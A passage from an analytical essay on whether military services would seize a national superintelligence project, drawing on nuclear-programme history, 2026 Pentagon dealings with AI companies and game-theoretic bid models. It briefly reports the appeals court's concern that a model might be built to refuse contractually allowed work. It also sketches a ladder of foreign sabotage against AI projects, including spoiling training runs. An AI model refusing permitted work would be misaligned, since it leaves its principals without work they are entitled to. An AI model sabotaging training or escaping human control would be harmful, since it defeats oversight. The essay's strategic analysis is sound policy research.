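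But Chinese leaders put a separate organisation, 22 Base, in charge of the warheads from the start, and the missile force had no authority over it until 1979. Around 1969, 22 Base began moving its main store from Qinghai to a mountain site deeper inside China. Stokes thinks one reason may have been fear of losing warheads during the unrest, though he also mentions the danger of a Soviet attack.

### Pakistan

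Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a civilian leader, launched Pakistan's bomb programme in 1972, soon after the country lost a war with India. He gave the work to the atomic energy commission and later to a separate uranium enrichment project under the metallurgist A. Q. Khan. By 1977 the army had a role in the programme, because its engineers were building Khan's plant at Kahuta. In July of that year, when Pakistan was still years away from a working bomb, the army's chief, General Zia ul-Haq, overthrew Bhutto after a disputed election.

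Zia gained control of the nuclear programme by taking control of the state. The coup grew out of a domestic political crisis, and there is little evidence that the bomb was the reason for it. Even so, this is the clearest case of an army gaining control of an unfinished nuclear weapons programme by unlawful means, and the army has kept most of that control ever since.

Civilians returned to office after Zia died in an air crash in 1988, but the new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, did not gain control of her father's nuclear programme. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, President Ghulam Ishaq Khan kept its secret files himself and gave them to the military when he had to leave office in 1993. He was a former civil servant who had helped to oversee the programme for years, so the army regained the files by a civilian's choice, without another coup. A civilian prime minister, Nawaz Sharif,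 ordered Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998. Prime ministers now chair the body that formally controls the weapons, but few people doubt that the generals would have the final say.

An armed service could therefore gain control of a superintelligence project without seeking it. In a country where soldiers sometimes overthrow governments, the most likely route is a coup carried out for other reasons. A forecast based only on the services' interest in AI would miss this route and how hard the result is to reverse. Even after Benazir Bhutto won an election in Pakistan, the people who held the nuclear secrets could decide not to share them with her.

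### Brazil

The armed forces ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985, so they had no need to take a nuclear programme away from civilians. In the late 1970s they started a secret programme alongside the official one, which bought reactors from West Germany and was open to international inspectors. The navy developed centrifuges to enrich uranium for submarine fuel, the air force worked on laser enrichment, and the army planned a graphite reactor that could have made plutonium. The air force also dug a deep shaft at its Cachimbo base in the Amazon that looked very much like a nuclear test site.

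This is roughly what Halperin's theory predicts. The navy had the further advantage that it was already responsible for submarines, and it got the furthest. Civilians returned to power in 1985, and Brazil never built a nuclear weapon. President Fernando Collor closed the Cachimbo shaft in front of the cameras in 1990, but the navy kept its centrifuges because they were for making submarine fuel rather than a bomb.

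Brazil's three small projects probably progressed more slowly than one large one would have, and none of the services gained control of the whole effort. A similar split in AI would be less reassuring, because several services could each start with a copy of the same model, whereas each Brazilian service had to work out how to make its own nuclear material. To stop the work, a president would then have to find every copy, and closing a physical site would not be enough.

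### India

India's government kept the bomb away from the armed services for longer than any other government considered here. The physicist Homi Bhabha built up the country's atomic energy commission after 1948 and answered directly to the prime minister. When Indira Gandhi approved India's first nuclear test, in 1974, she consulted a handful of scientists and advisers. Army engineers dug the test shaft in the Rajasthan desert, but the services had no part in the decision.

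Some Indian officers wanted a larger role. General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, who became army chief in 1986, had argued openly for an Indian nuclear force earlier in the decade. But there is no well-known case of an Indian service trying to take over the laboratories or the weapons. India tested again in 1998. In 2003, nearly thirty years after its first test, it gave the services a formal role by creating a joint command to manage its nuclear forces under a council chaired by the prime minister.

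India's generals may have been patient because they had little choice. They did not control the scientists, the nuclear material or the secret budget, and Indian politicians had worked since independence to keep the army out of politics. The arrangement also left India less prepared to use its bombs, because the air crews who would have had to drop them learned late how to do it. If a government kept its armed forces out of a superintelligence project, officers might similarly complain that they would learn late how to use what it produced. That would be a good practical argument for letting them in, whatever their motives.

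### How often officers made a bid

The count depends on how "completion" is defined. In the table, a programme is complete at the country's first test explosion, and a service that started its own project counts as having made a bid for control.

| Country | Who ran the programme | What officers did | Bid before the first test? | Unlawful act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Beria's committee, then a civilian ministry | Arrested Beria for the politicians in 1953; some joined the 1991 coup | None known | Yes, in 1991 |
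| France | A civilian agency and a joint military command | Rebels asked for the bomb at Reggan in 1961 | No | Yes |
| China | Nie, under Zhou and the party | A regional commander reportedly threatened to seize the test site | No | Yes, if the report is true |
| Pakistan | Civilians, then the army | Overthrew the government in 1977 | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Each service separately | Started three secret projects | Yes | No, under the military government's own rules |
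| India | Scientists under the prime minister | Argued for a nuclear force | No | No |

Officers made a bid for control before the first test in two of the six countries, Pakistan and Brazil. France would be a third if a programme counted as complete only once it had a bomb that an aircraft could carry into battle, which France did not have until 1964. Officers broke the law in four countries, but they did so before the first test only in Pakistan, where they were after the government rather than the bomb. In none of the six cases did a service clearly break the law to get an unfinished weapons project for its own sake.

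However, four out of six is not a fair estimate of how often officers break the law, because Sokolski and Tertrais chose exactly those four countries as examples of political crises that put nuclear weapons at risk. According to the book, such crises have affected four of the nine states that built nuclear weapons. The book omits Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal, and including it would lower the share to four in ten. Even that share doesn't measure the chance that a service will try to take over a programme, since most of these crises began over something else.

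Secrecy probably hides other bids for control, especially lawful ones. If a Soviet marshal had asked for the warheads in 1950 and been refused, there would be little trace of it outside archives that are still partly closed. The nuclear record may also understate how early a service would try to take control of an AI project. Officers lost little by waiting until someone else had built a working atomic bomb, because an unfinished one is useless to an army, whereas an unfinished superintelligence project would already have useful models.

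## How are defence organisations behaving towards AI now?

The United States has no superintelligence project, but its armed forces already use models from the companies that would probably supply one. How the Defense Department treated those companies in 2025 and 2026 is therefore the closest thing to direct evidence of what it would want from such a project. It might want only access to good models, or it might also want to decide how the military uses them. It might even want to direct what the companies develop next, which would come closest to taking over a project.

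Civilian appointees made nearly all the important decisions. The two who matter most are Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. They call the Department of Defense the Department of War, as President Trump ordered in 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name.

### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for defence contractors. In the main one (Department of War, 2026), he told the department's senior leaders, agencies and operational commanders to make the military an "AI-first" force. He also launched seven "pace-setting projects" and told every part of the department to make its data centrally available for training and analysis.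 The memorandum was the department's third AI acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

The order about data may matter more than the slogan. An army that keeps its maintenance records and intelligence reports to itself can decide who trains models on them, but it loses much of that power once the records and reports are in a common store. The department could also invite companies to train versions of their models on its data, including classified data, inside its own secure facilities. Its officials would then help develop at least the military versions.

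Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" in Michael's office. The team can waive any requirement not set by statute, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth's list of barriers included testing and the approvals a system needs before it can operate. Hegseth, a civilian, was weakening security rules because he wanted the models sooner, whereas the officers in the earlier example of a project that asked for protection gained influence by writing such rules.

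Hegseth also wanted the department to have its own computing power on military bases, with help and capital from private companies. Trump had already ordered the department to build data centres on military land. If a company ran its best model in one of these data centres, soldiers might already be guarding the chips, though the company could still keep the passwords.

The services have been less ambitious in public. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, which covers the Air Force and the Space Force, also promises an AI-first force, but the dominance it seeks is in air and space. This fits Halperin's view that a service cares most about its essential work, since a service can use AI to help it fly and fight without owning the laboratory that develops it.

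### The services' chatbots and GenAI.mil

The services began by building separate tools. The Air Force launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT in 2024. In 2025 the Army, which had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing data security. That concern may well have been sincere, but the decision also left soldiers with the Army's tool.

Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the department then unveiled GenAI.mil, a common platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, in December 2025. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok followed on 31 August 2026. All three can handle sensitive but not classified information.

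Cameron Stanley, the civilian head of the department's AI office, said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He said perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before the platform launched. If the two figures are comparable, the number of users grew 25-fold in less than ten months.

Many of these people may not use it for much. One official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or use it to build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves). But another official had banned staff from bringing in any product they had not run through AI at least once.

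GenAI.mil gives a civilian-led office more say over which models the services use. As with drones and computer networks, civilians chose a joint arrangement.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude was missing from GenAI.mil because of a dispute between the department and Anthropic, Claude's developer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

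American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department's AI office gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. When they discussed GenAI.mil that autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

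Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

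Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments like Defense six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Following Trump's order, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause any work that used Claude. A civilian department running a superintelligence project could likewise lose a supplier because of a quarrel between that supplier and the military.

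Serving officers barely appear in this dispute. Another under secretary and the department's chief information officer formally recommended the label, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. All three are civilians. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Like Nakasone on OpenAI's board, they do not speak for any of the armed services.

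The dispute was more about how the military could use Claude than about who held it. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, but Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once a model is on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two restrictions were only promises in a contract. So the department and its contractors could probably have run their copy of Claude for a week without Anthropic, although they would have needed the cloud companies that hosted it.

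However, the department could not make the next version itself and still depended on someone else for it, as the Air Force did for its bombs. Even a good model soon falls behind its rivals, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He had some reason for concern. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction, which no commander would want to do in the middle of an attack. But Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any other part in operational decisions. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and telling him that they were "very close".

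Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record mentions only the two that Anthropic had refused to drop.

OpenAI also says it sets limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the department accepted those terms, its dispute with Anthropic cannot have been only about whether limits existed. The department may have cared more about who interpreted them, or about Anthropic's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government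 had wanted to make an example of a critic.

### Two rulings on the supply-chain label

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she agreed that the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

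The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the label during an active military conflict, and on 25 September they upheld it two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that those intentions were irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department believed its contract allowed. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said the law did not apply to a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

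The majority's reasoning could lead the department from controlling how AI is used to controlling how it is developed. If a company's design choices can make it a security risk, officials have a reason to ask how it trains its models, and perhaps to demand changes. Seventeen former national security officials raised a related worry in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if the department might blacklist it for any safeguard officials disliked.

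On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open at that point, and the label under the second law remained in force.

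Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude. It had used the model in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. In May it reached agreements to put other companies' models on its classified networks, and by September Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude. He told reporters, including Vincent, that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, since any supplier might fall behind, and his main remedy was to buy several models.

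### Committees, task forces and a new name

Congress, not the Pentagon, created the body that gives the services their clearest role in planning for more advanced AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and lists 13 members by office.

- Seven are senior officers: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau.
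- Six are civilians: the deputy secretary of defence, four under secretaries (including Michael) and the head of the AI office.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman lead the committee together, and the secretary can add other members. The committee has to forecast the path towards artificial general intelligence, study what rival countries are doing, propose a policy for adopting and overseeing systems more advanced than any that exist, and consider how people could override them. But it has no power to build such a system or take custody of one, so the officers on it have little more than membership and access to information.

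The committee has to meet at least every three months, so if it started on time, it should have met at least twice by December. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the public part should help show how seriously the services have taken the work. The committee's powers expire at the end of 2027, which could be a problem if AGI arrives in 2028.

The White House chose a different group to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. His post, reprinted by RedState (2026), names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office; and Michael. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and none of them is a serving officer. The force coordinates the government's dealings with companies, consumer groups and religious organisations,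 among others, so it is an unlikely headquarters for a secret weapons project. But it gives the president a small group that could plan one without asking the services first.

In November the Pentagon's AI office renamed itself the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley said its mission was now to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that "super intelligence" is just the administration's name for AI, and that some experts think it more aspirational than accurate.

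"Sovereign" is harder to interpret, and Stanley did not define it. In the technology industry, it usually describes AI that a country can run under its own laws, on computers it controls. It could also mean AI that the government owns and develops itself, but Stanley's other remarks fit the first meaning better. In September he praised the department's relationship with the leading laboratories and said he wanted to use America's commercial dominance. The office's programmes and contracts also stayed the same after the name change. In July it had given Accenture an $821 million order, but this was for work on its data platform and does not look like the start of a government laboratory.

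### The cryptography request

The clearest attempt to influence research came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department but is an intelligence agency rather than an armed service. In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted the companies to do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinated with it.

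OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have refused a complete pause. They said on 5 December that they had promptly told the government about the weaknesses they found in cryptography and were consulting it on what to publish. But they argued that slowing down legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that their tests were continuing. The NSA did not immediately answer a request for comment.

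The NSA would have had good reasons to ask. Its job is to break foreign codes and protect American ones, and a careless publication could have damaged both. It has done something similar before. Around 1980, after academics had begun to publish important work on cryptography, the agency sought a system for them to send it their papers before publication. Some took part voluntarily, and the agency did not take over their universities.

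Even so, the same request could apply to research on AI systems that improve themselves. If a company agreed to limit that work to a small team coordinating with the NSA, the agency would learn about each advance before almost anyone else and could try to delay the next one. That would give it more influence over the approach to the critical point than any service now has.

The NSA's conduct also shows how loosely the department's parts are coordinated. Lin cites news reports that the agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, around April. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk only weeks earlier.

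### Access, use or development?

| Act | Who was responsible | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chatbots, 2024–25 | The Army and the Air Force | Access on each service's own terms |
| GenAI.mil, from December 2025 | Civilian leaders of the Defense Department | Access for everyone |
| "AI-first" strategy, January 2026 | Hegseth | Faster access and freedom of use |
| Action against Anthropic, from February 2026 | Trump, Hegseth and Michael | Freedom of use, and probably punishment |
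| Steering committee, due by April 2026 | Congress | Advice on AI more advanced than today's |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | The White House | Coordination |
| Request to pause research, reported in December 2026 | The NSA, an intelligence agency | A say in development |

Someone who expected a takeover could see these acts as preparation for one. The department wants computers on its bases and data in one place, and it has shown that it will try to ruin a supplier over two contract clauses. If it would go that far over a chatbot, it would hardly leave a private company in charge of a system that could decide a war. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, already see the AI push as changing who has the authority to make decisions, as well as what tools they use.

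The Pentagon may instead be behaving like a demanding customer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Most armed forces would probably agree, since a company that sells them a fighter aircraft does not expect to approve its missions.

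The department's behaviour is better explained as that of a customer than as an attempt to take control of Anthropic. When Anthropic refused its terms, the department went to other companies and told its contractors not to deal with Anthropic. That would be a strange way to treat a laboratory it hoped to acquire. The only threat that suggested forced control of the company's product was to use the Defense Production Act, and Hegseth dropped it within days. But he also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which a customer who only wanted better terms would not need to do.

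So far, the department has mainly wanted access to AI and freedom to use it, with some early interest in how companies develop it. This gives only limited reassurance about a superintelligence project, because the department could stop using Anthropic's models only while other companies had models that were about as good. If a single project were far ahead of everyone else, the department would have no comparable alternative and would be much more tempted to use compulsion.

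The armed services' silence is also hard to interpret, because they owed much of their success over the atomic bomb to civilian appointees. Generals who want fewer restrictions on AI don't need to campaign for this now, because Hegseth and Michael are doing it for them. The generals' own ambitions would be easier to judge if a future defence secretary refused them what they wanted.

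## Would a service act before the critical point or wait?

Generals who are satisfied customers today might become dissatisfied if one project pulled far ahead of the others, and they would then have to decide when to try to take control of it. Early in a project, a service has much more power than the managers, because it has troops, allies in Congress and regular access to the president, while the managers have engineers and computers. After the critical point, the managers might have a system that could plan, persuade and break into networks better than anyone the service employs. A service that waited might therefore lose its chance, though by acting early it might start a quarrel over a project that later failed.

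The service's deadline is the moment when the managers become able to resist it, which may come somewhat before or after the critical point.

### Why a promise to share might not be enough

Suppose the managers promise a service full use of the system once it works. Both sides might prefer that to a struggle. But the managers would have gone from weak to strong by the time they had to keep the promise.

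Political scientists call this a commitment problem, an idea they developed to explain wars between states. Because fighting is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to a war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one. They may hide or misstate how strong they are, or they may have no way to make each other keep the agreement. Fearon illustrates the second reason with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back.

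The same problem can lead a declining state to attack a rising one. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised to leave Austria's interests in the Balkans alone, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. This can happen even if neither side misreads the other or is especially greedy. A general could like and trust the managers of a superintelligence project and still worry about what they, or their successors, would do when they no longer needed the army.

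*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives how large a shift in power must be to cause a fight. Let d be the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy, and Δ the coming rise in the stronger side's chance of winning. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. A rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough if fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, but no rise is enough if it would destroy half, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. So a project whose staff could wipe every copy of the weights when troops arrived might be safer from seizure than one whose system would survive a struggle intact.

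No authority can enforce agreements between the states in Fearon's argument, but the president can make the project's managers keep their word to a service, with help from Congress and the courts. As long as that holds, the commitment problem mostly goes away. It returns if officers think that whoever runs the system will soon be beyond anyone's control. Powell also applies the argument to factions within a state that cannot commit themselves to a division of its resources, and finds the same mechanism in an earlier model of coups. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war between states in the run-up to superintelligence. The risk of a fight should be smaller inside a country with working courts, at least until the system is more powerful than the courts.

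A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. The managers could similarly give the service something to keep, such as its own chips. A copy of the weights would be a riskier gift because it is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The managers might refuse the service a copy for the same reason.

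### A simple model of a bid

A small model can illustrate how a service might weigh these considerations, though nobody has measured any of the numbers in it.

Let the benefits of a finished superintelligence be worth 1 to the service, whichever of the four motives it has for wanting them. The service believes with probability q that the project will succeed. A bid for control works with probability p and costs c either way, and a failed bid leaves the service with nothing. If it does not bid, it expects a share s of the benefits. Bidding is then worth qp − c and waiting is worth qs, so the service bids when

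q(p − s) > c.

With p = 0.5, s = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the service bids once q exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third. If it fears complete exclusion, s is 0 and the threshold falls to 0.2. The commitment problem can therefore lower the threshold even if the managers sincerely offer a fifth of the benefits, because a service that doubts the offer will last beyond the critical point will treat s as 0.

An unlawful seizure would cost much more and probably be less likely to work. With p = 0.3, s = 0.2 and c = 0.6, q would have to exceed 6, so the service never bids. At that cost, a seizure would need more than an 80 per cent chance of working even if the project were certain to succeed.

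The model undervalues lawful bids because it assumes that a service whose bid fails loses its share s. When Truman refused to hand over the atomic bombs, the services kept their role in looking after them and later asked again. If a service keeps its share after a failed bid, the condition becomes qp(1 − s) > c, and the threshold in the first example falls from a third to a quarter. Requests that take little effort and leave the service no worse off if refused are worth making even when success looks unlikely.

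A rival service could raise or lower the threshold. Suppose another service has an even chance of getting the project and would share nothing. In the original model, s falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the threshold falls to a quarter. But competition also makes a bid harder to win, and if p drops to 0.4, the threshold returns to a third. These calculations omit an important difference from the quarrels over missiles and drones, in which a service that lost one year could try again the next. Fearon points out that repeated dealings do not help the gunslingers cooperate, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead. If an air force and a navy each thought this contest would be the last, neither could count on a later turn, and they would depend more on the defence secretary to act as sheriff.

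A race against a foreign country has mixed effects too. Suppose officers think the project has a 0.3 chance of success under civilians, just below the first threshold. If they think military security would raise it to 0.4, bidding is worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so they bid. But if they think changing management would waste months and cut the chance to 0.2, bidding is worth nothing and they wait. An officer who sincerely wanted to beat China might therefore leave a well-run civilian project alone.

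The values would also change as the project advanced. Officers would become more confident that the project would work, while their chance of taking it over would fall. The next table keeps s at 0.2 and c at 0.1.

| Stage | q | p | q(p − s) | Does the service bid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | No |
| Obvious progress | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Close to the critical point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 | No, but only just |
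| Past the critical point | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | No |

On these numbers, the service would gain from acting only in a middle period. That period would last longer for a service that expected to get nothing, since with s = 0 the third row becomes 0.27, well above the cost. But q is the officers' estimate, which may lag far behind what the engineers know. If officers still put q at 0.2 when the true figure was 0.9, they could miss the period without ever deciding to wait.

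### Would officers notice in time?

The project's managers would have reason to exaggerate their progress when they wanted money and to play it down when they wanted generals to stay away. Officers who knew this would discount both kinds of report. Fearon described the same hidden-information problem between states.

Outsiders already find it hard to judge how near the critical point is. In September 2026, Anthropic argued in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information, and proposed three public measures of progress inside the leading laboratories: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power. A secret government project would probably stop publishing such figures. A service would then depend on its own people inside the project, so even a seat on the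 board could be very useful as a source of warning.

Anthropic's figures suggest rapid change. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. A person was involved in all of the work that Anthropic measured. A large share of the work also need not mean a large gain in speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report found AI had made research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

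OpenAI's results in November were also uneven. Its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The company warned that some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to give them.

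People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that the researchers who handled the first stage of training credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the company says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

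Google DeepMind gave a contrary report in October. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But at the end of November, the company's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. An officer trying to estimate q from public statements could find support for almost any view. None of these companies has published a figure for k, which is how much further improvement each improvement produces.

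Measures of the finished models look steadier than measures of the research. OpenAI's version of a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. If the two are comparable, the difference is only about 0.6 points a quarter, which would be easy to miss. On this evidence, progress is still fairly gradual, so officers have some time to notice it but little reason for alarm.

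Gradual progress should also make a fight less likely. In another of Fearon's models, which Powell discusses, two sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as territory. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and they never fight. It resists only when there is a sudden jump in power. A service facing steady progress might likewise accept a series of small losses of influence because no single loss would be worth a crisis.

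Sudden progress would give a service more reason to act but less time. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI has to meet only once every three months. With a tenfold speed-up, its members could fall two and a half years' worth of progress behind between meetings.

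Commanders might not believe the news. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. The Air Force took years to make the long-range missile a priority, and it understood rockets much better than most officers understand AI research. But people can doubt that AI is dangerous without doubting that it is powerful. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump called fears about the technology's risks "a hoax" in September, though Trump has also declared that whoever wins AI wins. A general who held both views would have a high q and little fear of what the system might do to its owner.

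A service that recognised the danger of exclusion would still have to make a bid. In 2007 the Air Force waited six months for an answer to its bid over drones, which was rejected. A bid through the budget would usually take longer. If officers noticed the danger only a few months before the project's managers could resist them, a presidential order might be the only lawful route still fast enough. A service that already had people guarding the project would be in a much better position.

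### Protection against foreign sabotage

A foreign threat could bring a service into the project long before its commanders had formed a view of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build one unopposed. The rival might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else, and either would threaten other states' survival. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems to be heading for a monopoly of power. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

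Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. In the United States, different organisations would probably respond to each.

| Attack | What the attacker might do | Who would probably respond |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Read the staff's messages or break into their phones | Counter-intelligence agencies such as the FBI |
| Covert sabotage | Bribe an insider, or quietly spoil a training run | Counter-intelligence agencies and Cyber Command |
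| Open cyberattack | Disable the cooling or the power supply | Cyber Command |
| Physical attack | Fire missiles at the data centre | The Army, Navy and Air Force |
| Wider conflict | Attack other targets | All the armed services |

An intelligence agency could deal with many of the early threats, but only armed forces could protect a data centre from missiles, and even they might fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A remote site would also make the staff more dependent on whoever guarded the roads and power lines.

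The standoff would also give the military offensive work. To deter sabotage, a state has to be able to sabotage its rival's project in return, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop the ability to do this through cyberattacks. The units preparing these attacks would need to know how training runs work and which projects were dangerous. So they would have good reasons to study their own country's project, and might well understand it before the rest of their service did.

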